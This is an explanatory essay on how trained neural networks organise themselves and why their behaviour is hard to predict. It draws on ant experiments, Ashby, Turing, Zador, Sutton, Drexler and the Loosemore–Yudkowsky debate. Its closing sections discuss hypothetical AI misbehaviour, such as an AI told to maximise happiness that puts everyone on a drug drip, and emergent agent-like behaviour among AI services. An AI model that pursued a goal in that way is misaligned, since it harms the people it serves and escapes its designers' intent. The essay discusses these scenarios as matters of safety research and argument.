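# Self-organisation in complex learning AI systems and the limits of predicting their behaviour

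## What does it mean for an AI system to organise itself?

Self-organisation is the formation of order in a system through the interactions of its parts, without anyone specifying the resulting arrangement. Scientists use the word for crystals, flocking birds and the scent trails of ants, and it also describes much of what happens inside modern artificial intelligence. Chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs mostly run on neural networks. The designers (the people who choose a system's architecture, data, objective and training procedure) set up a process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers. An internal organisation forms among those numbers, whereas engineers write the inner workings of an ordinary program themselves. Alan Turing proposed teaching machines in a similar way in 1950, long before it worked well.

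As a result, engineers can have an exact copy of such a system and still not know how it will behave in a situation they have not tried. People disagree about how fundamental this ignorance is, partly because "self-organising", "emergent" and "unpredictable" each have several meanings.

### Order from interactions

Pharaoh ants leave scent on their way to and from food, and other ants follow the scent and add to it. In *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016) gave each of twenty colonies a Y-shaped bridge with identical sugar solution at the end of both arms, and counted the traffic for an hour. Traffic was clearly heavier on one arm in 7 of the 20 trials with weak solution, 9 of 20 with medium and 4 of 20 with strong. In the other 40 trials, neither arm had clearly heavier traffic. The usual explanation for the uneven trials is feedback, which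 doesn't require any individual ant to prefer left or right. An arm that happens to pick up a little more scent early on attracts more ants, which leave more scent.

Knowing how the parts behave can also be a poor guide to how the whole behaves. Ants mark the way to rich food more heavily, so theorists had expected the richest food to produce the strongest bias, but in the experiment it produced the weakest. I'Anson Price and colleagues suggested, after seeing the result, that a single ant's deposit makes a large proportional difference on faintly marked arms.

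Emergence, which writers often confuse with self-organisation, is the appearance of system-level behaviour that is not evident from the rules governing the parts. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, distinguish emergence, which concerns the relation between two levels, from self-organisation, in which a system acquires structure without outside control. A system can show one without the other. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a stricter definition, under which a system has emergent properties only if it allows a new and shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. The equations for flowing water, for example, do this without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this stricter sense makes a system easier to predict, so designers would benefit if trained networks had a lot of it. People often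 use the word differently, calling an AI system's ability emergent because it surprised them.

What counts as order depends partly on who is describing the system. *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, by Gershenson and Heylighen, describes a system with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits, so the system becomes less ordered. An observer who records only the letter, a or b, sees entropy fall from 1 to 0.97 bits and concludes that the system has become more ordered. Gershenson and Heylighen infer that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems that one could apply to almost anything that changes over time. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, therefore asks only when the description is useful,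 and leaves open whether it is useful for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. One reason to think it is useful for them is that their designers act at one level, by choosing data and an objective, but care about what happens at another.

### Ashby's objection

The term "self-organisation" comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined it in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that no machine can do this in the strict sense.

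In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (1999) retraces Ashby's argument that no machine can organise itself. By a machine's organisation, Ashby meant the rule that takes its present state to its next one. To organise itself, a machine would have to change that rule. If it does so whenever it reaches a certain state, then the full rule has two clauses and has not changed. For example, a heating system that switches to summer settings on 1 May has a single year-round rule with a date in it. If a signal from outside changes the rule, then the source of the signal did the reorganising. The system can be redefined to include that source, but the enlarged system again has one fixed rule.

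Shalizi doubts that this is what most people mean by self-organisation, and the ant example supports his doubt. The ants' rule for following scent stayed the same for the whole hour while a pattern grew. The ordinary definition requires only that order increase, which can happen under a fixed rule.

*More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby's treatment of two cases. In the first, separate parts join up, which Ashby considered "perfectly straightforward". In the second, a machine seems to change from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Ashby rejected this second case: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine appears to do this only when it is one half of a coupled pair and the other half drives the change. Ashby's homeostat, an electrical device that regained its balance after disturbances, had this structure, with an upper level that randomly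 reset the connections of the lower one.

A neural network in training goes from behaving badly to behaving well, so the objection applies directly to it. The training procedure is the other half of the pair.

### How training works

A neural network is a large formula made of many small, similar pieces called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). Its output goes on to other units. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are mainly the weights. The architecture determines how many units there are and which ones are connected. In a large language model, the input is text in numerical form, and the output is a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

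Training begins with random parameters, so the network's output is initially noise. A random-number generator produces these parameters from a starting number called the seed, which also fixes other random choices, such as the order of the data. The designers have also chosen an objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. For a language model, this is initially a prediction error, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next.

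Gradient descent is the method that does the pushing. For every parameter *w*, the training program works out the slope of the error *E*, meaning how fast *E* would rise if *w* rose slightly. It then moves the parameter a short way downhill:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of *E* with respect to *w*)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the designers choose, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. The program computes the gradient on a small batch of data, takes one step, and moves on to the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. Each slope depends on the current values of other parameters, because a unit's contribution depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The parts interact through this dependence, and no one decides at any step that a given unit should deal with verbs.

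Language models usually go through later stages of training as well. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The designers may never supply a correct answer. Both stages start with the parameters from earlier training, so they rework an organisation that already exists.

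In Ashby's terms, the training program is outside the network and changes the network's rule for turning inputs into outputs at every step. The network and training program together follow a fixed rule, the update formula above.

### Two units that start alike

A network small enough to work through by hand shows where internal roles come from. It has one input *x* and two hidden units, which sit between input and output. Each unit multiplies *x* by its own weight, *w*₁ for unit 1 and *w*₂ for unit 2, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output *y* is the sum of the two units' outputs. The two training examples are *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, and the output should be 1 for both. The error is half the squared difference between *y* and 1, summed over both examples, and the learning rate is 0.1. On each example, the slope of the error with respect to a unit's weight is (*y* − 1)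 × *x* if the unit is active and zero if the unit outputs zero.

Both weights start at 0.01. When *x* = 1, each unit outputs 0.01, so *y* = 0.02 and each weight has a slope of −0.98. Both weights rise by 0.098, to 0.108. When *x* = −1, both units output zero and neither weight changes. Because equal weights always receive equal updates, they stay equal at every later step, and both settle at 0.5. The network then gives the correct output for *x* = 1 but still outputs 0 for *x* = −1, however long training runs.

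Now unit 1 starts with a weight of 0.01 and unit 2 with a weight of −0.01. When *x* = 1, only unit 1 is active, *y* = 0.01, and the slope of −0.99 raises *w*₁ to 0.109. When *x* = −1, only unit 2 is active (−0.01 times −1 is positive), and *w*₂ falls to −0.109. In one step, the gap between the weights grows from 0.02 to 0.218. After fifty steps, the weights are about 0.995 and −0.995. Unit 1 responds to positive inputs and unit 2 to negative ones, and the network's output is within about half a per cent of the target for both examples.

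| Starting weights (unit 1, unit 2) | Weights after long training | Output for *x* = 1 | Output for *x* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01, −0.01 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01, 0.01 | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01, 0.02 | 0.495, 0.505 | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a random difference does not always help. In this network, the two units specialise only if their starting weights have opposite signs. If a coin toss decides each sign, half of all runs fail. With ten hidden units, the chance that all ten starting weights have the same sign is 1 in 512, so nearly every run succeeds. This makes success easy to predict, but which unit ends up with which job is as random as before.

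Nobody assigned the roles. There were two because the data contained two cases, and the random seed determined which part of the system took on each.

### Organised by itself or by its designers?

De Wolf and Holvoet allow a self-organising system to take in data from outside, provided the data are not control instructions, and they warn that whether a system counts as self-organising depends on where one draws its boundary. If the boundary encloses only the network, training looks like highly intrusive control, since an outside program changes every parameter at every step. If the boundary also encloses the training program, the updates are internal, and only the data and the objective remain outside. The objective is an instruction, but it concerns the output. In the two-unit network, it penalises wrong answers but does not specify which unit should handle negative numbers.

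During training, a network organises its own internal arrangement, including any behaviour that results from it that nobody asked for. It does not organise its own goal, because people chose what to reward and what to show it. In *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson accepts a similar split for engineered systems in general, where designers determine only part of the behaviour. In a trained network, training fills in what the designers leave unspecified.

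Krakauer and colleagues would object more strongly to the idea that language models organise themselves. They contrast "knowledge-out" systems, such as molecules in a fluid, where simple identical parts produce complex behaviour, with "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complex environment. Language models belong firmly to the knowledge-in group. They absorb vast amounts of human writing, and training adjusts each component individually, so little of their order arises without outside input. This is a fair point about where the order originates, but it does less to show that anyone chose the form the order takes inside the network, which a designer would need to know to foresee the model's behaviour.

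There is no settled test for how much of a system's organisation comes from the system itself and how much from outside it. *Self-Organization* (Shalizi, 1997) proposes that a process organises itself if the amount of information needed to predict it grows over time, but restricts this definition to processes whose outside input is constant or purely random, and training data are neither. Shalizi lists learning among the hard cases and admits to having "only the vaguest notion" of how to tell self-organisation from organisation by something else.

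The term "self-organising" also appears in the name of one particular algorithm, the self-organising map, which the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s. Its units sit on a grid, each with its own list of numbers. For every data point, the algorithm finds the unit whose list is closest, then adjusts the lists of that unit and its neighbours on the grid to be slightly closer to the point. After many rounds, neighbouring units respond to similar data, and the grid becomes a map of the data set. The method needs no correct answers and passes no error back through layers of units. Today's language models do not work this way, and calling them self-organising does not imply that they do.

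### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A system is *unpredictable from the design* if nobody can foresee its behaviour from the architecture, data and objective before training. It is *variable between runs* if repeating the training procedure with another seed gives a different result. It is *unpredictable on new inputs* if people cannot foresee what it will do in untested situations, even when they can examine the trained system.

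Behaviour can be unpredictable from the design without varying between runs, and the reverse is also possible. If every seed produced the same behaviour and that behaviour astonished the designers, it would be unpredictable but would not vary. The two-unit network's results vary with the seed, yet anyone can work out by hand beforehand that half the runs will succeed.

The small network also shows why new inputs are a separate problem. Its training data covered only 1 and −1, and a designer who wanted the square of *x*, or the constant 1, would have supplied the same two examples. Yet after a successful run, the network outputs 3 for *x* = 3, not 9 or 1, because two units of this type can only extend in straight lines. The architecture therefore determined an output that the data had left open. One can see this by reading two weights, but not by looking through billions.

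All of this is compatible with complete determinism. With the same code, data and seed, on hardware that does its sums in a fixed order, training gives identical parameters every time. The outcome is fixed, but somebody can predict it only if they can work it out in advance with the time and information they have.

Variation between runs is the easiest of the three to reconcile with this. Each seed determines its own outcome, but designers pick the seed arbitrarily and can't tell from the number what the outcome will be. With new inputs, designers can find out what the model does with any one of them by running it, but there are too many to run them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just twenty fragments.

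The length of the calculation makes it hard to predict the result of training from a system's design. Each update depends on the one before, so the obvious way to learn where training ends is to carry it out. Gershenson's review describes complex systems as having "no shortcut to the future", and attributes this to new information that interactions generate. In a deterministic machine, the starting conditions and the rule fix everything that follows, so this information can be new only to someone who has not worked through the steps. A long calculation can still have a shortcut. In the successful runs of the two-unit network, the remaining error in each weight shrinks by a tenth at every step, so the size of each weight after *n* steps is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ. Setting *n* = 50 gives 0.995 without running the training.

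## Why would a complex AI system have to organise itself?

Designers would have far less trouble foreseeing an AI system's behaviour if they wrote its internal organisation themselves, as engineers do for ordinary software. There are several arguments that designers can't do this for a sufficiently complex system. These arguments are based variously on the labour involved, the amount of information, the variety of situations to deal with, and the record of past attempts. Some of them prove much less than their supporters think.

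### Turing's sixty programmers

In 1946 Turing told Ashby in a letter that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing. Two years later, his report *Intelligent Machinery*, unpublished until the late 1960s, described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units wired largely at random. In the A-type machine, every unit was a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. In the B-type, each connection also had a device that could alter the connection, and Turing thought a teacher could organise such a network through "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He suggested that the cortex of a human infant is a machine of this kind.

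In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing gave a practical reason for teaching a machine. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years, if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method and proposed writing a program for a child's mind, then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short.

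Turing also saw a drawback. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though they might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing's labour estimate is now a weak argument that a complex AI system must organise itself. Programmers wrote the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in a little over thirty years, and it runs to about 40 million lines and over a billion characters. Turing's sixty workers would, however, need nearly 23,000 years to type in a large neural network with 100 billion parameters of five digits each. But a hand-written program for the same job might be much shorter than the network, so this figure doesn't settle the question either.

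A remark earlier in Turing's paper points to a better argument. To program a machine to imitate a person doing a calculation, he wrote, "one has to ask him how it is done" and translate the answer into instructions. People can explain how they do long division, but they can't explain how they recognise a friend's face in enough detail for a programmer to use.

### A genome is too short to list a brain's wiring

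The human genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. It has 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds and so worth two bits, which makes about 6.2 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by something like 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

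The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did this calculation with slightly rounder numbers in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), and concluded that the genome of a large-brained animal must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. A small nervous system's wiring diagram can fit in the genome. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold about 200 million bits, while a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs at most 90,000 (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

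Some writers infer that learning must supply any complexity a brain has beyond its genetic specification. *Lost in translation*, an article on brain complexity, presents learning as the only conceivable source. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin and the author of *The Self-Assembling Brain*, rejects the inference. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he complained that some AI researchers say a gigabyte of genetic information is so little that "it has to be all learning", although a growth process can turn it into much more. Zador's examples support him. Related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig.

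The calculation also exaggerates how much information a brain needs. *Constructive connectomics*, a study of how nerve fibres find their targets, argues that a full list of connections allows for too many wirings, most of which no growth process would produce. Take a grid of a million neurons, each connected to its four nearest neighbours. Listing the connections takes about 80 million bits, but the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies them all. Real wiring rules are more elaborate. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that cells with a common ancestor have similar gene activity, and that the resulting gradients across the brain guide growing fibres over long distances. Each cell can follow such a rule using only local information.

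If growth were fully deterministic, the genome and the machinery that reads it would completely describe the wiring, however many connections there were. Any further information would have to come from accidents during growth or from experience. *Lost in translation* is therefore right about a narrower point, that a genome of fixed size needs experience, not just accidents, to add details that match an animal's particular surroundings.

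The same reasoning applies to an artificial network. Its code, data and random seed together determine every parameter, and the code, built around the one-line update formula, is short. A simple process can produce a complicated result, so the size of a trained network is no evidence that its designers failed to specify the process that made it. The data makes up most of the length of that specification, and for a language model the data is text written by people other than the designers.

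Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how short a description of a working network could be. They gave every unit in a network for reading handwritten digits a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of any two units and output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole larger network. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, used the small one to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle. Eventually, about 2,000 parameters could generate a network with about 600,000, which read 94 per cent of unseen digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy dropped to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

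On a harder task, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent accuracy, against 89 per cent after full training. Those ratios are far below 600,000, but they show that some capable networks have compact descriptions. However, gradient descent found those descriptions, and the researchers could not have written either the 2,000 numbers or the 600,000 by hand.

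### Growth without a shortcut

Hiesinger also claims that there is no quicker way to get the information in a brain than to let the brain grow. According to Princeton University Press, his book extends this claim to artificial networks, whose information must also unfold in a process that takes time and energy. During growth, active genes make products that change which genes become active next, so a given step may be possible only once and only after all the earlier ones. In *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he used the example of an apple seed. Biologists know that it will become an apple tree because other apple seeds have done so, but in his view they could not have read this in its DNA.

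Hiesinger used Rule 110, a procedure for colouring rows of black and white cells, as a mathematical parallel. A cell in the next row is white if the three nearest cells in the row above are all black, if they are all white, or if only the left one is black. Otherwise it is black. This rule can produce patterns of unlimited complexity, and a proof from the 1990s showed that it can carry out any computation, given a suitable first row. Hiesinger concluded that the only way to learn what row 1,000 looks like is to produce the rows before it.

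The proof only rules out a general method for answering every question about where a pattern will eventually lead. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, if the first row is entirely white, so is row 1,000. Hiesinger conceded that Rule 110 is "not a good model for brain development at all". He used it to make the safer point that a tiny rule can have a very complicated result.

A process without a shortcut can still have a dependable result. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired that experimenters can kill half the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in development and still get a normal system. Each surviving cell continues its own growth program, and together the survivors fill the space. People can predict such a result from earlier cases, as they do with apple seeds, without deriving it from the genome.

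Useful AI has turned out not to need biological growth. Some researchers simulate a genome, a growth stage and selection among the resulting networks. Hiesinger acknowledged that this takes orders of magnitude more computing power than ordinary training and had never given better results. He thought it might be needed for human-like intelligence, for which he told TechTalks there was "currently only one known solution and path". Large language models, which start with a fixed architecture and random parameters, have since taken on a far wider range of work than the single-task systems he was comparing with brains. This is evidence against growth as a requirement, but not against self-organisation, since Hiesinger accepts that gradient descent also has some features of self-organisation.

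### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) approached the question through control. He defined "variety" as the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number in bits. He imagined a game in which one player supplies disturbances, a second player (the regulator) responds, and a table gives the outcome of each pairing. In this table, the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes.

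Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has two responses. At least one response must then serve four or more disturbances, so there will be at least four different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs eight responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts the general rule in this form, with each quantity in bits:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

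Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses. K is buffering, such as thick walls that reduce the effect of the weather before a heating system has to react.

A chatbot's users can send more different messages than anyone could list, and a great many of them need different replies. The law therefore rules out a chatbot with a small stock of answers. But it only sets a minimum number of responses, whatever their origin, so it doesn't show that the system has to learn. For example, a calculator that adds two twenty-digit numbers can correctly add any of 10⁴⁰ possible pairs using a procedure that an engineer can write in a few lines.

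Ashby's argument from variety to learning depends on disturbances that change between generations but stay constant within each. In his summary of *Design for a Brain*, quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he wrote that the organisms that survive best under these conditions are born with a mechanism that their surroundings shape into a suitable regulator. Zador makes a similar point about fruit-eating animals. Evolution can build in a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the local groves are. A designer who doesn't know what a system will encounter has the same reason to leave part of it to be learned. The reason is weaker for anything that stays the same everywhere, such as grammar or the laws of motion, since a designer could in principle build that in.

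Turing reasoned that if a teacher's only signals are rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of those signals, so the teacher needs other channels too. Training a language model to predict text avoids this limit by producing an error for every word fragment in an enormous body of writing. From these errors, the network can learn a wider variety of responses than any team of programmers could supply by hand.

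### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern in the history of AI research that he thought researchers kept failing to learn from. They build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a more general method overtakes their system because it can use more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

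| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it | Part played by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search on special hardware, which beat the world champion in 1997 | Small |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search combined with learning from self-play, about twenty years later | Large |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | Large and growing |
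| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks | Large |

According to Sutton, the success of statistical speech recognition started a change that spread through all of language processing over several decades.

Chess fits Sutton's lesson that methods able to use more computation win, because he counts search as one of those methods, alongside learning. It is awkward as an argument for self-organisation, though, because IBM's 1997 program, Deep Blue, largely did not form its own way of playing. Engineers wrote its search procedure and much of the formula it used to judge positions, and it still played better than they could. Learning reached the top of computer chess later. Stockfish, for years the leading hand-built program, adopted a neural network for judging positions in 2020 and eventually dropped its hand-written formula.

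People also designed parts of the winning systems. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the network does not have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. Zador points out that the structure of the visual cortex inspired convolution, and suspects that many more such constraints remain to be discovered. He would build in more than Sutton would, but he suggests optimising the wiring itself, as evolution does. He also proposes, half-jokingly, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for much of today's training as "supervised learning". In both views, an automatic search determines most of the detail.

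Sutton's explanation for the pattern is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should build in only the methods for discovering them. The history can't establish that, because it covers particular researchers' attempts, made while the price of computing was falling exponentially. It is an impressive guide to which approach will win in the next field, since the same thing happened in fields as different as Go and speech recognition, but Sutton is still generalising from cases he chose.

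### Large systems that people did specify

Computer chips suggest that size alone doesn't force engineers to give up specifying a system's parts. A modern processor can have tens of billions of transistors, but engineers still describe what every part should do, and software turns the description into a layout that preserves those functions. Thousands of people can divide the work because each part has a short, exact specification. The team that builds an adder, for example, needs to know very little about the rest of the chip. Operating systems depend on the same kind of division. They have plenty of faults, but when an engineer finds one, they can usually trace it to particular lines of code and say what those lines were meant to do.

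Nobody can state exactly what recognising a face or translating a poem involves, but people can supply examples and judge results, which is all that training requires of people. This largely explains which software is trained and which is written by hand. Payroll programs and databases, whose tasks people can state exactly, are still mostly hand-written.

Go shows that an exact statement of the task is sometimes not enough. Its rules fit on a page and every finished game has a definite score, yet programs built by hand over decades lost to a system that learned. Their builders had no workable method for getting from the goal to good moves. A designer needs both a statement of the task and a method for carrying it out, and training can substitute for either.

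Even a hand-written program is not predictable to everyone. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Turing could have worked out the answer from the program's instructions, which he understood because he had written them. The engineers who train a network can also read all its parameters, but no one chose those values, so there are no design reasons to look up.

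### Dividing the work into services

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems each perform a bounded task, such as translation. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could come to cover any task that people wanted done. People would set concrete goals and limit the information and resources available to each part. This resembles the chip designers' method because each part has a definite job, although the parts may be learned and nobody may be able to explain how they work.

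Drexler's proposal would limit self-organisation but not eliminate it. He accepts that deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so, and that services could still show problematic emergent behaviour. He also calls for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from arising in a system of such services. A translation service would still have to be trained, because no one can write out how to translate. Drexler adds that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation, so a narrow job may call for a broadly trained network, whose internal organisation would extend well beyond that job.

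Since 2019, developers have mostly trained general models and then adapted them to many tasks. They chose to put so many abilities into one network for commercial and technical reasons, and the arguments from labour, information and variety don't show that they had to.

### Is the necessity logical or practical?

The arguments that a complex AI system has to organise itself can support a claim about discovery, that people can find a suitable arrangement of a network's numbers only by running a process that forms one. They cannot show that any behaviour of a trained network logically requires self-organisation. A trained network is a finite list of numbers. Copying the file produces a second system that behaves identically but was never trained, and someone could in principle have typed the same numbers without any training.

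Nobody has proved that a program for vision or conversation can't be written by hand. Discussing whether exact laws govern human behaviour, Turing observed that no circumstances would entitle anyone to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." Similarly, decades of failure to write such a program make one unlikely to appear soon, but they can't show that none exists. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that there is a barrier in principle, because it is difficult to derive a complex system's overall behaviour from its parts.

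The practical case for letting a system organise itself is much stronger for some abilities than for others. There is no such case for arithmetic, and the leading chess programs used hand-written rules to judge positions until learning displaced them in about 2020. People have tried for decades, with large budgets and ingenuity, to hand-build systems that recognise speech or hold an open-ended conversation, but the only systems that do these things well are ones whose internal organisation formed in training.

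## Does it follow that behaviour cannot be derived from the design?

Even if people can find a good arrangement of parameters only by running a process that forms one, they might still be able to work out beforehand how the resulting system will behave. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), Richard Loosemore argued that they can't. He first posted the argument in 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Some well-known results in computer science seem to support him, but each covers less than people often suppose.

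### Loosemore's argument

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. A system that behaves intelligently in the real world must contain many parts that interact and adapt.
2. Such systems tend to show regularities, at the level of the whole, that nobody can derive mathematically from the rules governing the parts.
3. Designers who know the parts, their interactions and the architecture therefore can't be sure how the whole will behave until they have built a complete version and let it develop in a real environment.
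4. Nobody can therefore guarantee good behaviour in advance, and AI research has to proceed by experiment.

Loosemore was arguing against researchers who wanted to build a system from parts that use Bayesian inference (updating probabilities in light of evidence) and expected the whole to reason the same way. He wrote that assembling many simple adaptive parts usually produces chaos. Sometimes the system locks into one state, and occasionally it shows ordered behaviour quite unlike the rules of its parts. In his view, the trouble comes from the mechanisms that let a system learn its own concepts and connect them to the world, and every useful system needs these mechanisms.

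A neural network in training clearly has interacting, adaptive parts. The claim that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole is less certain. Loosemore based it on the systems people had studied, and conceded in a postscript that he had "overwhelming indications" rather than a definitive case. He also ruled out only absolute guarantees of good behaviour, and called other indications of it "a different matter".

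Loosemore's main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some groups of cells never change. A glider, made of five live cells, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, and a glider gun produces gliders endlessly. Loosemore asked for equations that would derive descriptions of all such regular forms from the rules. He was sure that no such equations exist.

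A computer program can come closer to this than Loosemore allowed. It could go through all finite patterns in order of size, run each for more and more steps, and print any that reappeared, whether in the same place or further along. It would eventually list every unchanging pattern, every repeating one and every traveller like the glider. But it would find them by running them, which amounts to automated experiment, and Loosemore was asking for a derivation.

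The example supports his conclusion about guarantees less well. Anyone who runs a glider for four steps on an empty grid has proved that it will travel forever, because the same pattern has returned under the same rules. Enthusiasts first found gliders by watching the game, and then used them as signals in patterns that can carry out any computation. People can therefore guarantee some things about a system even if they can't derive everything about it, and an experiment may show them what to prove.

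### The replies

Loosemore's main opponent on the list was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on safe AI. In a message that Loosemore (2005) reproduced in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Yudkowsky asked for one piece of technical understanding from the field that helped anyone predict specific observations better than chance. He wrote that he had given up "blind exploration" in his own work and would understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

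Loosemore compared the Bayesians to ancient astronomers, who could fit any planetary motion by adding more circles to their model. Yudkowsky's answer appears in Loosemore's *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005). If ellipses took too much computation to calculate, astronomers would have to approximate the planets' elliptical orbits with circles, but they would choose better circles if they knew about the ellipses. In the same way, an ideal theory of reasoning could guide engineers whose machines can only approximate it.

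Loosemore replied that he had never questioned what a Bayesian system could do on an infinitely large computer, but doubted that a real one, with all the learning machinery it would need, would behave as a whole the way its parts did. He was right that a standard for judging how well a system reasons isn't enough to predict what a system built from approximations will do. Yudkowsky's request for a prediction was also fair. Loosemore's argument gives designers a reason to expect surprises but no way to tell which behaviours will be surprising, so they can't use it to decide what to test.

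In *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005), Michael Wilson, who worked on related ideas, agreed that predicting everything an advanced AI would do was impossible. He said the Singularity Institute needed only the AI's goals to stay within certain bounds, and any amount of emergence was acceptable inside them. Wilson hoped to achieve this by combining rational components so that the whole was always rational too, a property that Loosemore thought no complex system had. Wilson thought this was probably achievable with unlimited computing power, and was still looking for a practical design. Today's large neural networks are not built this way, so his approach gives no assurance that their goals will stay within bounds.

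In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) aimed at "biasing the odds", making good behaviour much more likely than bad, rather than guaranteeing it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) A proof that a system would always act for human benefit would need a formal definition of human benefit, which moral philosophers have failed to agree on. If the proof depended on the system's surroundings, it would need a formal description of those too. Their suggestions include teaching a system ethics in stages that suit its development, and keeping people closely involved when it first begins to improve itself.

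This is a sensible retreat, but it still depends on a kind of prediction, because designers can't bias the odds without knowing which choices shift them and in which direction. They could learn this by experimenting on many systems rather than deriving it from first principles, but Goertzel and Pitt had no advanced systems to experiment on.

Loosemore himself later made strong predictions about systems that nobody had built. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) attacks scenarios such as one in which an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore blamed these scenarios on an imagined design that has explicit goals and treats its own logical conclusions as beyond question. He argued that a superintelligent system would know its reasoning could go wrong, so it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. It would become what he called a swarm relaxation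 system, in which many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly worded goal could cause a disaster. He concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become dangerous in the way these scenarios describe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the same essay, is more cautious and calls the redesigned system "(probably) safer".

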